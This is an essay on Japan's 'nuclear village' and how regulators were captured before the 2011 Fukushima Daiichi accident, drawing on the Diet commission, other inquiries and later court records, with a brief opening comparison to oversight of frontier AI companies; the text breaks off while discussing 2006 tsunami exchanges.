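# Japan's "nuclear village", regulatory capture before Fukushima, and the question it raises for frontier AI

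## The nuclear village and the idea of regulatory capture

"Nuclear village" (*genshiryoku mura*) is the common Japanese name for the network of electric utilities, reactor makers, officials, politicians, academics and media companies that supported nuclear power in Japan. Regulatory capture, a term from economics and political science, occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in March 2011, Japan's parliament, the Diet, created its own inquiry, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC, or the Diet commission). In July 2012 the commission concluded that the industry had captured its regulators. The case is relevant to frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems of the day, because a few AI companies also hold much of the technical knowledge and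 employ or fund many of the people who judge the risks.

The accident began with a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan at 14:46 on 11 March. Units 1, 2 and 3 of the plant, which belonged to Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), were running and shut down automatically. A reactor keeps giving off heat after shutdown, and most of the equipment that removes that heat needs electricity. The earthquake cut the plant's outside power supply. About fifty minutes later the tsunami flooded the emergency diesel generators, the seawater pumps and much of the wiring, which left most of the plant in station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power. Fuel damage began in Unit 1 that evening, in Unit 3 on the morning of 13 March and in Unit 2 on the evening of 14 March, according to the TEPCO analysis in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation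 Commission* (NAIIC, 2012), the English summary of the Diet commission's inquiry. All three cores melted, and hydrogen explosions tore open reactor buildings. About 150,000 people fled the evacuation zones, according to the commission's full Japanese report, *東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会 報告書*.

### The members and what they wanted

Ten regional utilities stood at the centre of the network, each with a monopoly on household customers in its territory. The most powerful was TEPCO, which supplied greater Tokyo. Just before the accident, Japan had 54 reactors, which generated nearly a third of its electricity (Kingston, 2012, *Japan's Nuclear Village*). A reactor is expensive to build and fairly cheap to run, so its owner loses money whenever it stands idle. The utilities mainly wanted the state to let them keep existing plants running without long shutdowns or expensive rebuilding. They lobbied for this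 together through their association, the Federation of Electric Power Companies (FEPC).

The reactor makers, Toshiba, Hitachi and Mitsubishi, wanted orders, and the government's 2010 energy plan called for fourteen new reactors. In return, the makers offered technical expertise. Kingston writes that both utilities and government agencies relied heavily on the makers' specialists, which made it awkward for either to overrule them.

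The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) promoted nuclear power because Japan has almost no oil of its own. It also supervised the whole electricity business, so a utility that fell out with METI over a reactor had to deal with the same ministry on everything else. METI needed the utilities to invest their own money in carrying out national policy. Its officials could also hope for well-paid jobs at the companies after retirement, through the practice of *amakudari* ("descent from heaven").

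Two bodies oversaw nuclear safety. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of METI, was the main regulator and inspected the commercial plants. The Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), an expert body in the Cabinet Office, wrote the safety guidelines and reviewed NISA's work. Both had limited powers. The NSC's guidelines were not law. NISA could ask a utility for a backcheck, a reassessment of an existing plant against a newer guideline, but it could not order a backfit, which would have required the owner to bring the plant up to the new standard. *Examining Regulatory Capture* (Kurokawa and Ninomiya, 2018) says that no ministry or regulator ever put the legal framework for backfitting in place. Kiyoshi Kurokawa chaired the Diet commission, so the article restates the commission's case and does not independently confirm it. NISA wanted cooperation and data from the utilities, since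 they knew their plants far better than it did.

University engineers wanted research money and a voice in policy, and officials wanted experts who looked neutral. Advisory councils, which deliberate on a ministry's plans before they become policy, served both groups. In *原子力の運営体制のあり方について* ("How nuclear power should be run"), a paper to a government round table, Tetsunari Iida (飯田, 1999), then a researcher at a Tokyo think tank, counted the seats on four nuclear councils and subcommittees. University teachers held 35 of the 101 seats, the electricity business held 16, and consumer and environmental groups held two. Iida thought the professors gave bureaucrats cover for decisions that were really political, and he proposed that academics advise such bodies without a vote.

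Host towns wanted work and revenue. The sociologist Hiroshi Kainuma visited six of them in 2006 and 2007 for *原子力ムラの秩序はいかにして可能か* ("How is order in the nuclear village possible?") (開沼, 2010). Firms connected with a plant employed someone in roughly a quarter to a third of local households. Fukushima Daiichi had 4,000 to 5,000 regular workers, and each reactor's periodic inspection brought in another thousand, who filled the guesthouses and restaurants for a month or two. State grants and property tax paid for roads and public halls. But revenue from a plant falls as it ages, while the halls still need upkeep, so the towns came to ask for more reactors. One local opponent compared the arrangement to a worn-out American car that burns fuel and may break down any minute, yet seems too good to throw away. Kainuma interviewed only about twenty people on short trips, which is enough to understand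 the motives but not to estimate how many residents shared them.

The utilities were also very large advertisers. Media companies wanted a share of the budget, reporters wanted access, and politicians wanted contributions. Kingston reports that during the Fukushima crisis TEPCO's chairman was in China, treating favoured media figures to a luxury trip. The political scientist Ryunoshin Kamikawa (上川, 2016) covers still more groups in *原発の政治学（三・完）* ("The politics of nuclear power"), with separate chapters on labour unions and the courts.

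### How one ministry came to promote and regulate

Japan originally had two nuclear bureaucracies. The Science and Technology Agency (STA), created in the 1950s, was responsible for research, the fast breeder reactor and much of the fuel cycle. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), METI's predecessor, was responsible for commercial power stations. Both promoted nuclear power, and from the late 1970s both also regulated it, each in its own field. The oil shocks of that decade made the programme a matter of national security and, as Kurokawa writes in his preface to the NAIIC summary, gave it a momentum that civil society could not scrutinise. The NSC, created in the same period, should have supplied an outside check, but Kurokawa and Ninomiya point out that it began within the STA.

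Iida described MITI and the STA as two rival villages, each with its own council to endorse its plans. By custom, the Atomic Energy Commission, which the STA staffed, reported first, and MITI's council then issued a nearly identical report. The custom broke down after December 1995, when the STA's prototype fast breeder, Monju, had an accident and its operator concealed video of the scene. MITI did not want its own plans to fail along with the breeder. On 20 January 1997, its council approved the use of plutonium fuel in ordinary reactors without waiting for the Atomic Energy Commission, which agreed eleven days later.

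The STA's troubles left MITI the stronger of the two just as the government was reorganizing all its ministries. The plan included a new nuclear safety agency inside MITI's successor. Iida objected in January 1999, while the matter was still undecided. He argued that regulation had become less critical because regulators and industry felt they belonged to one community, and that the remedy was to bring in outsiders. He wanted the regulator placed in the new environment ministry, or else an NSC with more staff and powers of inspection. The government went ahead with its plan. In January 2001 MITI became METI, the STA merged into the education ministry, and the new safety agency, NISA, opened inside METI, attached to the agency responsible for energy supply.

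Iida's paper is valuable because its warning came twelve years before the accident and so cannot be a product of hindsight. At least one informed observer could plainly see the conflict of interest before NISA existed, though seeing it was not enough to predict how NISA would treat a particular plant.

### Where the phrase came from

Iida used "nuclear village" throughout the 1999 paper and cited a February 1997 article in the magazine *Ronza* that had the phrase in its title. That is an early use, though perhaps not the first. Iida used *mura* (village) to mean a society that puts its own order and interests above public values, maintains an official position that contradicts what everyone privately knows, and treats dissent as a breach of the peace.

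Others have used the phrase differently. Kainuma, writing the year before the accident, applied it to the host towns. According to a footnote in the same study, journalists and scholars had already used it for places that depended economically on nuclear plants, and people in the industry had used it as a joke about how closed they were. *Hooked on Nuclear Power*, which counts local governments as members of the village, notes that the wider Japanese public came to know the phrase only after March 2011. Kingston also includes the financial sector. In Kingston's account, members quarrelled bitterly among themselves but shut out anyone who questioned nuclear power as such.

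At a session of the Atomic Energy Society of Japan, *「原子力ムラ」の境界を超えるためのコミュニケーション* ("Communication to cross the boundary of the 'nuclear village'"), researchers observed that the village has no settled definition. They worked from the hypothesis that outsiders help create its boundary by naming it. The lack of a definition is a real problem, even if one might discount the researchers' view because the society represents many of the people given the label. If supporting nuclear power is what makes someone a villager, then the finding that villagers support nuclear power is circular, and membership cannot be evidence of misconduct.

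In the findings of its English summary, the Diet commission made its central charge by describing a "cozy relationship" between operators, regulators and academic scholars, without using the term "nuclear village". The key term in the preface to the Japanese report is *kisei no toriko*, the standard Japanese translation of "regulatory capture"; *toriko* means "captive".

### The safety myth

Besides money and jobs, the groups shared a public claim, whether or not they all believed it, that a serious nuclear accident could not happen in Japan. They repeated this claim, known as the safety myth, until insiders relied on it. In *Nuclear Village and Risk Construction in Japan*, Sarjiati describes the image of nuclear power as "safe, cheap and reliable" as something the village built to shape how the public saw the risk.

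Utilities reassured towns that their nuclear plants were safe, and those assurances later became a reason not to improve the plants. If new research called for stronger pipes or a higher sea wall, a utility that did the work would reduce the danger, but it would also concede that its earlier assurances were wrong and give an argument to anyone suing to close the plant. The Diet commission said that both TEPCO and the regulators feared these consequences. The regulators had approved the plants and would have to defend the approvals in court.

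Two examples show the myth's influence among experts. In 1997 the seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi argued that the official guideline was too weak because it assumed an earthquake of at most magnitude 6.5 directly beneath a plant, although government bodies had accepted that shocks of 6.8 or 7.1 could occur even where there was no active fault. According to Iida, the administration, the NSC and the utilities all avoided a proper response. (Ishibashi later sat on the Diet commission, so it included at least one long-standing critic.) In 2007 the engineer Haruki Madarame, who would chair the NSC at the time of the accident, testified for a utility in a lawsuit whose plaintiffs said that two backup generators might fail at once. Madarame replied, in testimony quoted by Kingston, that worrying about such things would "make it impossible to ever build anything."

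It is hard to tell from the remark whether Madarame was being cynical or sincere. The difference matters for any inquiry because people who know a claim is false tend to leave documents showing that they knew, while sincere believers leave no such documents.

### What "capture" means

The classic statement of the idea is by the economist George Stigler. *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The state can help firms in ways they cannot help themselves, by paying subsidies, keeping out new competitors, holding back rival products and fixing prices. In return, the industry gives politicians votes and money. The public bears the cost, but each person's share is so small that hardly anyone finds it worth learning about, let alone organising against.

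Later writers have defined regulatory capture differently. Ernesto Dal Bó's review *Regulatory Capture* (2006) distinguishes a broad sense, in which special interests influence any kind of state action, from a narrow sense, in which a regulated monopoly manipulates the agency that regulates it. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), use a stricter definition, under which regulation must consistently or repeatedly shift away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and the industry must have caused this by its own intent and action. Kingston's much looser definition requires only that regulators defer to the industry's wishes and advance its agenda. The Diet commission describes regulators in a footnote as captives who devote themselves to maximising the industry's profits, and in its main conclusions it describes a reversal of roles between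 regulator and regulated.

Whether Japan's regulators were captured depends largely on whether the definition includes the industry's intent. The Diet commission observed that nuclear law made promoting nuclear power its primary purpose and did not put public safety first. An official who went easy on a plant may simply have been doing what the law and the cabinet wanted. That would be bad, possibly disastrous, policy, but under the stricter definition it would be capture only if the utilities had worked to bring it about.

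Cultural capture fits this account least well. It is capture through shared training, status and outlook, without any payment or promise. James Kwak developed the idea in the Carpenter and Moss volume to explain how American financial regulators behaved before the 2008 crisis. Kwak suggested that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as their own kind, look up to, or meet socially. Kurokawa makes a different claim in the preface to the NAIIC summary, calling the disaster "Made in Japan" and tracing its roots to obedience and groupism across a whole nation. Kwak's mechanism needs only a small professional world, such as the one in Washington and New York.

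### Four routes and the traces they leave

An industry can win over a regulator, or an expert who advises one, through payment, career prospects, control of information or a shared outlook. The evidence for each is in a different kind of record.

Payment is the simplest to document because research grants, lecture fees, political contributions and advertising contracts all leave financial records. So do designated donations, which are company gifts to a university that name the professor whose research they are for. These records show the amount and date of a payment but not which way the influence ran, because a company may well give money to people who already agreed with it. Determining that would require knowing whether recipients changed their views after the money came, or judged differently from colleagues who received none.

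Career prospects can influence officials without any money changing hands at the time. An official who hopes for a company post in five years has a reason to be accommodating now. Job histories should therefore show patterns such as a vice-presidency passing from one retired official to the next. They should also show researchers losing grants and promotions after rejecting the village consensus, if Kingston is right that this happened, though Kingston gives no figures. Job histories will always understate the effect, because the hope of a post also influences people who never get one.

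Signs that a regulator depends on the industry for information include official guidelines with sentences written by a company, tests that an operator ran on its own plant, and too few specialists at the regulator to check a calculation. The Diet commission found company-written text in the NSC's treatment of station blackout. Kingston notes that even after the accident, when the prime minister ordered computer "stress tests" of the reactors in 2011, the utilities ran them and sent the results to NISA and the NSC for review. Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable with any complicated technology, but regulators differ in whether they can repeat the industry's work and whether they ever send it back.

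A shared outlook leaves no record of a transaction, so the evidence for it has to be indirect. It includes matching assumptions in industry and government documents, committees with almost no outsiders, and experts who sided with the industry although they stood to gain neither money nor a job. But honest agreement based on good evidence would look much the same. The best test is probably how the group handled evidence against its view. Engineers who had good reasons to be confident of the magnitude 6.5 assumption could have answered Ishibashi in print and shown where the argument failed. If the file contains the objection but no reply, it is harder to explain the group's position as honest agreement.

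## What the official inquiries found in documents and testimony

Agencies and companies normally keep files like that internal. The Diet commission obtained some of them because parliament had given it legal powers that no other inquiry into the accident had, and much of the evidence for regulatory capture comes from its findings.

### How the Diet commission worked

The commission was the first independent inquiry set up by Japan's parliament, the Diet. Both houses voted unanimously to create it, under a law that took effect on 30 October 2011. Their presiding officers appointed Kiyoshi Kurokawa and nine other members on 8 December and gave them about six months. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International listed the ten as two doctors, two scientists, two lawyers, a diplomat, a businessperson, a journalist and a local resident. One of the lawyers, Masafumi Sakurai, was a former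 chief prosecutor. The resident, Reiko Hachisuka, ran the society of commerce in Okuma, one of the two towns where the plant stands. None of the ten was a serving official, a utility employee or a professor of nuclear engineering.

The commission had the legal power to demand documents. If someone refused to cooperate, it could ask a joint committee of both houses to use parliament's own powers of investigation. According to its full Japanese report, the commission used its power to demand documents for 13 items and never needed to go to the joint committee, because every witness it wanted agreed to appear. It also made more than 2,000 ordinary requests for material to TEPCO, the regulators and others. The power to demand documents probably mattered more than the 13 formal demands suggest, because an agency has less reason to refuse an ordinary request from a body that can compel it.

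The commission's interviews and hearings took more than 900 hours. In Japanese, it reported a cumulative total (*nobe*) of 1,167 people heard, which counts someone who appeared three times as three people. The English summary omits the word "cumulative", and the figure is usually cited as the number of individuals. Thirty-eight witnesses, mostly people who had held responsible posts at the time, testified at the commission's 19 public meetings. The commission broadcast all of these online except the first, which it held in Fukushima City. It also visited four nuclear plants and surveyed 10,633 evacuees and 2,415 plant workers.

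Parliament told the members of its commission to work without bias for or against nuclear power, and they took no position on whether Japan should restart its reactors. They also did not investigate anything that required entering the most radioactive parts of the plant, which later made it hard to determine what had broken in Unit 1.

### The decision to ignore long blackouts

During a station blackout, batteries and steam-driven pumps can keep cooling a reactor for some hours. The length of blackout that designers must plan for is therefore one of the most important figures in a safety guideline. Under the Japanese guideline, designers had to plan only for a short one.

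In the English summary, the commission wrote that NISA told the operators they did not need to consider a blackout, because the probability was small and other measures were in place. NISA then asked them to write a report explaining why. In the commission's Japanese text, the NSC decided in 1993 that a blackout was unlikely, that the plants could withstand one well enough, and that nobody needed to plan for a long one. The NSC had the operators write the reasons. The commission's verb for this, *sakubun saseru*, is the usual one for setting schoolchildren an essay. NISA did not open until 2001, so the English version must be wrong about who made the 1993 decision. Neither regulator changed that decision before the accident.

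The correction matters because people usually explain NISA's weakness by its place inside METI, but the NSC sat outside that ministry and still was not much of a check in this case. According to the government inquiry's interim report of December 2011, the NSC wrote its guidelines for its own second review of a plant, but the regulator also used them in the first. A mistake in a guideline would therefore pass both reviews.

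In its private inquiry, *福島原発事故独立検証委員会 調査・検証報告書* ("Report of the independent investigation commission on the Fukushima nuclear accident"), the Rebuild Japan Initiative Foundation (2012) also described an NSC meeting in July 2001 about a blackout at a plant in Taiwan. The generators and outside supply there had been sound, but damage to the plant's own electrical distribution equipment had cut the power. A member asked whether this could happen in Japan. A NISA official answered that boiling-water reactors, the type at Fukushima Daiichi, could last at least eight hours, and that power cuts in Japan lasted about thirty minutes. The discussion ended there. But that thirty-minute figure was for ordinary grid faults, which engineers can repair or bypass, and was irrelevant to an event that destroyed the switchboards inside the plant, as the tsunami did ten years later.

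The private inquiry also cited a public remark by NISA's first head, Yoshihiko Sasaki, that the utilities had a strong say in drafting the original guideline. The inquiry speculated that this might explain the word "short".

This is the strongest evidence of capture among the four episodes. A regulator may reasonably ask an operator for technical data, since the operator knows the plant best, but having the operator write the reasons for an official decision in its own favour is much harder to defend.

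### Severe accidents as a voluntary matter

The accidents at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979 and at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986 showed that reactors could suffer far worse damage than their designers had assumed. Other countries responded with safety requirements. From 1988 the US regulator made plant owners look for weak points in each reactor, and in 1991 it extended the search to external events such as earthquakes. By 1989 every French plant had a filtered vent, which releases pressure from the containment while holding back much of the radioactive material.

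Japan relied on the utilities to prepare for severe accidents voluntarily. In 1991 an NSC panel wrote that regulation should not prescribe how to handle a severe accident, because that depended on the operator's knowledge and on improvisation. In May 1992 the NSC "strongly encouraged" the utilities to prepare, and two months later the ministry asked them to. According to the private inquiry, the ministry gave two reasons for making this a request rather than a requirement. The first, which is more or less the safety myth, was that existing regulation had made a severe accident so improbable as to be unthinkable in engineering terms. The second was that the measures only reduced a risk that was already very low, and that the utilities knew best how to reduce it.

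The utilities studied their plants, reported in 1994 and finished installing equipment and writing manuals in 2002. They had considered only internal events, such as a broken pump or an operator's mistake. The plan was to add earthquakes and other external events as the methods for calculating their risk improved, but that never happened. The Diet commission also found that, because the measures were voluntary, the backup equipment did not have to meet the standard of the safety systems it was supposed to replace, and could easily fail before they did in an earthquake or a flood.

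A 2003 reform further weakened oversight of severe-accident measures. Utilities had been reviewing each plant about every ten years, and the regulator had checked those measures as part of the review. After TEPCO admitted falsifying inspection data, the government made the review a legal requirement. But officials thought the risk calculations were too immature to be legally required, so they left severe accidents out of the mandatory review, and the regulator stopped checking the measures regularly. The private inquiry's account of this change does not mention any lobbying by the utilities.

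Interest in binding rules came and went. In a review after the accident, the Japan Society of Mechanical Engineers dated the first moves toward them to about 2000 and wrote that research nearly stopped after the utilities finished their programme. In 2010 NISA announced that it would consider making severe-accident measures a requirement, and that December the NSC made the subject one of its own priorities. The utilities responded through FEPC, and the Diet commission found that their negotiating plans repeatedly sought to prevent new rules from causing trouble in lawsuits or leading to backfits that would keep existing reactors idle.

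In the June 2012 summary of its own inquiry, TEPCO defended the voluntary programme by listing the many ways it had prepared to get water into a reactor, including fire-fighting pipes and the system that drives the control rods. The tsunami had cut the power for all of them. This confirms the criticism of the programme, because having many pumps gives little protection against a power failure if they all depend on the same electricity.

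The private inquiry disagreed with the Diet commission on how much the voluntary status mattered in itself. It thought the larger failure was that nobody kept widening the programme after 2002, and it blamed this partly on complacency and partly on a drop in research funding. I would not read the two accounts as rivals, though. -->

A legal requirement would have given the regulator a reason to keep checking the programme and the utilities a reason to keep extending it.

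### The seismic backcheck

When TEPCO applied to build the first units at Fukushima Daiichi in the late 1960s, seismologists knew little about the area and thought its seismic activity was fairly low. The company designed the safety functions for a peak ground acceleration of 265 gal, a little over a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. In 2006 the NSC revised its seismic guideline, and the utilities took part in the preparations. NISA immediately asked every operator for a backcheck of its existing plants against the new guideline.

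In March 2008, TEPCO submitted an interim report on Unit 5. The report assumed ground shaking of 600 gal, more than double the original figure, and concluded that the unit was safe. NISA agreed, although TEPCO had checked only the reactor building and seven of the many pieces of equipment that mattered for safety. The 2009 interim reports on the other five units were just as limited.

The final backcheck report was due in June 2009, but TEPCO internally postponed it to January 2016. The company's unfinished calculations already showed that the plant needed considerable reinforcement, yet by March 2011 it had done none of it on Units 1 to 3. NISA also knew that the matter was urgent, but it treated the backcheck as the operator's own initiative and allowed the delay.

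TEPCO's internal schedule, which is better evidence than anyone's later recollection, shows that the company knew about the problem and postponed dealing with it. NISA's part is less clear, because tacit consent leaves few written records. NISA could not order a backfit, so it may have had few ways to hurry the company along, though it could at least have made the delay public. The delay mattered for tsunamis as well as earthquakes, because a completed backcheck would have covered the risk of a tsunami larger than the plant's design allowed for.

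### Failures the utilities did not ask for

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American plants to prepare for terrorism. Section B.5.b of the order required equipment and training for a total loss of power. NISA received this information but did not pass it on. The Diet commission accepted that some of it was sensitive for defence reasons, but thought NISA could have shared the rest and required the utilities to act. The commission wrote that the accident might have been preventable if NISA had done so.

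This episode fits the capture finding poorly, because the utilities can hardly have lobbied against a measure that NISA had not told them about. Secrecy or inertia would also explain it, as would the dislike of foreign ideas that the commission found among regulators generally.

The Japanese report gives other, similar examples. In 2006 the NSC began to revise its emergency guideline to match international standards on protecting residents. NISA objected because it feared that the change would alarm people near the plants and delay the government's plan to burn plutonium fuel, and the NSC gave way. In this case NISA served national energy policy at least as much as it served the companies. After an earthquake struck the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2007, NISA itself tried to plan for an earthquake and a nuclear accident happening together. Other government agencies and some of the host communities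 resisted because of the work involved, and NISA could not overcome their resistance.

### What the federation's lobbying shows

When the Diet commission examined how the industry dealt with its regulators, it concentrated on FEPC. It concluded that both sides assumed existing reactors must not stop, then looked for wording that each could accept. Its harshest criticism on the subject was that the regulators had uncritically accepted all of FEPC's proposed model of regulation and had sided with TEPCO to reduce the risk of losing lawsuits.

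FEPC approached academics as well as officials. According to the commission, it wanted to avoid, soften or delay any finding that cast doubt on existing reactors or past regulation. The report has separate sections on the industry's resistance to new international recommendations on radiation protection and on its dealings with radiation specialists. The utilities were also deeply involved when the Japan Society of Civil Engineers produced its method for estimating tsunami heights, which NISA adopted without examining closely.

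Earlier evidence also supports the commission's account of the fear of lawsuits. In June 2009, nearly two years before the accident, a University of Tokyo study group on nuclear law published an interim report, *原子力法制研究会 社会と法制度設計分科会 中間報告*. It listed the system's main defects, including that positions taken in court prevented a flexible response. The group had collected 136 problems from people who worked with the law.

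Lobbying plans are good evidence of what an industry wanted, and strong evidence of the intent that the stricter definitions of capture require. They are weaker evidence that the lobbying worked. The commission found that the regulators had their own reasons to give in, such as the fear of having to defend past approvals in court. They might have been lenient on old reactors even if FEPC had not lobbied them.

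### The government, private and company inquiries

Three other bodies investigated the same events. The cabinet set up the government inquiry in May 2011 under Yotaro Hatamura, an engineer who had spent his career studying failures. It had no power to compel anyone to cooperate and took testimony in private from 772 people. The Rebuild Japan Initiative Foundation, whose programme director was the journalist Yoichi Funabashi, organised the private inquiry, which also had no legal powers and published its report on the first anniversary of the accident. TEPCO's inquiry consisted of company executives, who had the most to lose from what the company's records contained, although they also had the best access to those records and to the plant.

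Between them, the inquiries obtained both public and private testimony. Witnesses may speak more freely in private than at the Diet commission's public hearings, but nobody outside an inquiry can check how it used private testimony.

The four reports reach many of the same practical conclusions. An expert committee that advises Niigata prefecture, home of TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, heard presentations on all of them. In *福島第一原子力発電所事故の検証* ("Examination of the Fukushima Daiichi accident"), the Niigata committee (2020) drew the common lessons that operators should arrange pumps and power equipment so that one event cannot disable everything, and should write manuals and hold drills for a total loss of power. The government inquiry's final report also examined severe-accident measures and how the regulators were organised, and set out International Atomic Energy Agency standards as background.

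The inquiries disagreed more about why Japan had not done these things earlier. The Diet commission identified regulatory capture as the root cause. The private inquiry's chapter on regulation put more weight on habits of thought, particularly the regulators' preference for checking the strength of buildings and parts over calculating how a whole plant might fail. That preference suited owners of old reactors, but it could have arisen without any pressure from the industry.

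### Did the earthquake damage Unit 1?

The sharpest factual dispute was over whether the earthquake damaged safety equipment in the fifty minutes or so before the loss of power. TEPCO said in its interim report that, as far as it could confirm, the shaking had damaged hardly any equipment important to safety. The Diet commission thought the company had blamed the tsunami too quickly, perhaps because it could call a tsunami unforeseeable. If the shaking had already broken something, protecting other plants against flooding would not be enough.

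The commission suspected a small loss-of-coolant accident, meaning a leak from a cracked pipe. The strongest shaking came about thirty seconds after the reactors shut down, so the successful shutdown did not prove the pipes had survived. Instruments recorded no sudden fall in pressure or water level, which ruled out a large break. But a hole of 0.3 square centimetres or less would not have shown up in those readings, yet it could have leaked tens of tonnes of water in ten hours.

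Testimony added to the suspicion. Workers on the fourth floor of the reactor building saw water gush out just after the earthquake. That floor holds the tanks of the isolation condenser, which cools the reactor by turning its steam back into water. Operators switched the condenser off eleven minutes after it started. TEPCO had always said they did this to follow a rule against cooling the reactor faster than 55°C an hour, but several operators told the commission that they wanted to check for a leak because the pressure was dropping quickly. Nobody in the control room remembered hearing Unit 1's relief valves, though Unit 2's had rumbled repeatedly. If Unit 1's valves stayed shut, a leak might have been relieving the pressure.

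The commission also questioned the timing of the power loss. The second big wave passed a gauge 1.5 kilometres offshore at 15:35, which other inquiries had taken as the time it reached the plant. It reached the plant later, possibly after one of Unit 1's two emergency power systems had already failed.

The commission stated this more firmly in English than in Japanese. In Japanese, it concluded that earthquake damage to Unit 1 could not be ruled out. The boxed conclusion in the English summary is similar, but the text below it states flatly that the earthquake contributed to the damage. The Japanese version is safer to cite. Kurokawa and Ninomiya later described earthquake damage only as a possibility and acknowledged that the evidence was indirect.

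The new regulator, the NRA, went through the commission's points one by one in *東京電力福島第一原子力発電所 事故の分析 中間報告書* ("Analysis of the accident: interim report") in October 2014. According to the Niigata committee's summary, the NRA found no sign that the earthquake had damaged important equipment and concluded that the tsunami had caused the power failure. In the same year, a subcommittee of the Science Council of Japan (日本学術会議) published a study of Unit 1, *東京電力福島第一原子力発電所1号機において発生した事故事象の検討*. One of the subcommittee's officers, Takeshi Matsuoka, has the same name as a reviewer of the Diet commission's report and is probably the same person.

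The Niigata committee spent longest on the question. Its panel on earthquake damage met 14 times and inspected parts of the Unit 1 buildings. The record of an August 2016 meeting lists Mitsuhiko Tanaka, a science journalist who had sat on the Diet commission, among the panel's core members, so the panel was not wholly separate from that earlier inquiry. The panel found no objective evidence that the isolation condenser was damaged, but no decisive proof that it was intact, because rubble and radiation had kept members from seeing all the pipes.

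The panel reached much the same position on the power loss. Estimates of when the water reached the turbine building ranged from 15:36 to 15:38, and the emergency system failed between 15:36 and 15:37. TEPCO's explanation, that seawater had soaked a switchboard, was possible, but the panel could not rule out a broken pipe in the basement, which nobody had been able to inspect.

On this evidence, the tsunami is the better explanation. No later inquiry that looked for physical signs of earthquake damage found any, and saying that such damage "cannot be ruled out" is a weak claim when nobody can inspect the equipment. The commission was still right to object to TEPCO's early certainty. Its findings on regulation hold whichever explanation is correct, because they concern what TEPCO and the regulators knew before the accident.

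### Would stricter rules have been enough?

Documents and testimony can show who knew about a risk, who wrote a particular sentence and who asked for a delay, but they show less where officials avoided writing things down. NISA gave some of its instructions on tsunami heights orally and kept no record of them, and the government's emergency headquarters took no minutes during the accident. The surviving files may understate how close the regulator and the industry were, or they may just be incomplete.

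The private inquiry tried to work out what stricter regulation of severe-accident measures would have changed, since no file records this. It thought that even if research had continued through the 1990s, too little was known about tsunami risk to prevent the accident altogether, but that better preparation could have allowed the crews to inject water and vent the reactors sooner, reducing the harm.

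The Diet commission was more hopeful about B.5.b, partly because the two inquiries were considering different measures. The private inquiry was considering a programme that depended on predicting the tsunami. B.5.b, the American order, covered what a plant would need after losing power, so it would have been useful at Fukushima even if nobody had foreseen the tsunami.

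## The ignored tsunami warnings, as traced in court

The main question in more than a decade of litigation was how far anyone could have predicted the tsunami. The courts also brought out evidence that the official inquiries had not published. Prosecutors questioned TEPCO's engineers in 2012 and 2013 but kept the records private. According to *TEPCO and its governance*, the journalist Toshihiro Okuyama's chapter in a ten-year review of the accident, the public learned what the engineers had said only from 2017 to 2019, when the engineers testified at a criminal trial and the prosecutors' files went into evidence. These records trace one decision, whether to protect Fukushima Daiichi against a larger tsunami, from 2002 to the week of the accident.

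### A method with no tsunami source off Fukushima

In 1999 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers set up a subcommittee to standardise how nuclear plants estimated tsunami heights, which published its method in February 2002. An engineer using the method picks the past tsunami that would have affected the site most and builds a model of the fault that best explains the watermarks it left along the coast. The engineer then runs many calculations, varying the fault within reasonable limits, and designs for the worst result.

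The variations gave some margin for error, but only around the past tsunamis the engineer started with. The method placed no tsunami source along the deep trench off Fukushima, because the historical record, which went back about 400 years, showed no large tsunami from there.

Researchers from TEPCO and other utilities sat on the subcommittee alongside academics, according to Justice Mamoru Miura's dissent in a case on the state's liability, in the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2022). The judgment does not cover who paid for the panel. Miura thought its members had concentrated on the calculation and had not treated the division of the sea into source zones as a major issue. If so, the academics may have endorsed sound mathematics without closely examining the assumption that mattered most for Fukushima.

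### The government's 2002 earthquake evaluation

On 31 July 2002 the government's Earthquake Research Committee, a body of officials and scientists under the education ministry, published a different view in its long-term evaluation of "tsunami earthquakes". In these earthquakes the fault slips slowly, so people feel little shaking but the tsunami is large. The committee counted three along the Japan Trench since the 17th century, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. None was off Fukushima, but the sea floor sinks beneath Japan at a similar angle and depth all along the trench. The committee therefore treated the trench as one zone. It concluded that another such earthquake could strike anywhere along it, and put the probability of one somewhere in the zone within thirty years at about 20%.

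NISA asked TEPCO what this meant for the plant. In early August TEPCO answered that such earthquakes happened only in particular places, and that there was no record of one off Fukushima. NISA told the company to find out the basis for the evaluation. TEPCO consulted one of the scientists involved, who had objected to the conclusion but confirmed that the committee's panel had reached it. Late that month TEPCO told NISA that the engineers' method did not require the company to assume an earthquake off Fukushima, and that it would treat the matter as a question of probability. NISA accepted this explanation, in Miura's view without checking it.

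The evaluation had real weaknesses. In March 2003 the committee graded its own confidence in the location and the probability as C, or "slightly low", on a scale from A to D. In January 2006 an expert panel of the Central Disaster Management Council, which the prime minister chairs, left the Fukushima earthquake out of its planning, although several panel members had argued for including places with no recorded earthquakes. The council's secretariat told the government inquiry that the council's choices needed very persuasive grounds because they would place legal duties on local authorities.

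According to the Tokyo High Court's 2025 judgment in a suit by TEPCO's shareholders, the Cabinet Office's disaster section would have preferred to hold the document back because it doubted that such thin evidence could justify large spending. It settled for a warning in the preface about the limits of the data. The government inquiry had recorded a milder explanation, that the section wanted readers everywhere to distinguish strong estimates from weak ones. Neither account mentions pressure from the utilities.

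Seismologists were divided, but the view that a tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench was not a fringe opinion. In a 2004 survey by the engineers' subcommittee, they gave it an average weight of 0.6, against 0.4 for the view that one would not happen off Fukushima. Hardly anyone expected the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 2011, in which several stretches of fault broke together.

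### What NISA told the utilities in 2006

The seismic guideline of September 2006 required plants to allow for tsunamis that were extremely rare but possible. Yuichi Kaido, a lawyer for victims in the criminal case, described the exchanges that followed in a commentary arguing for the executives' conviction. The commentary takes one side, but much of its account of these exchanges draws on the Diet commission.

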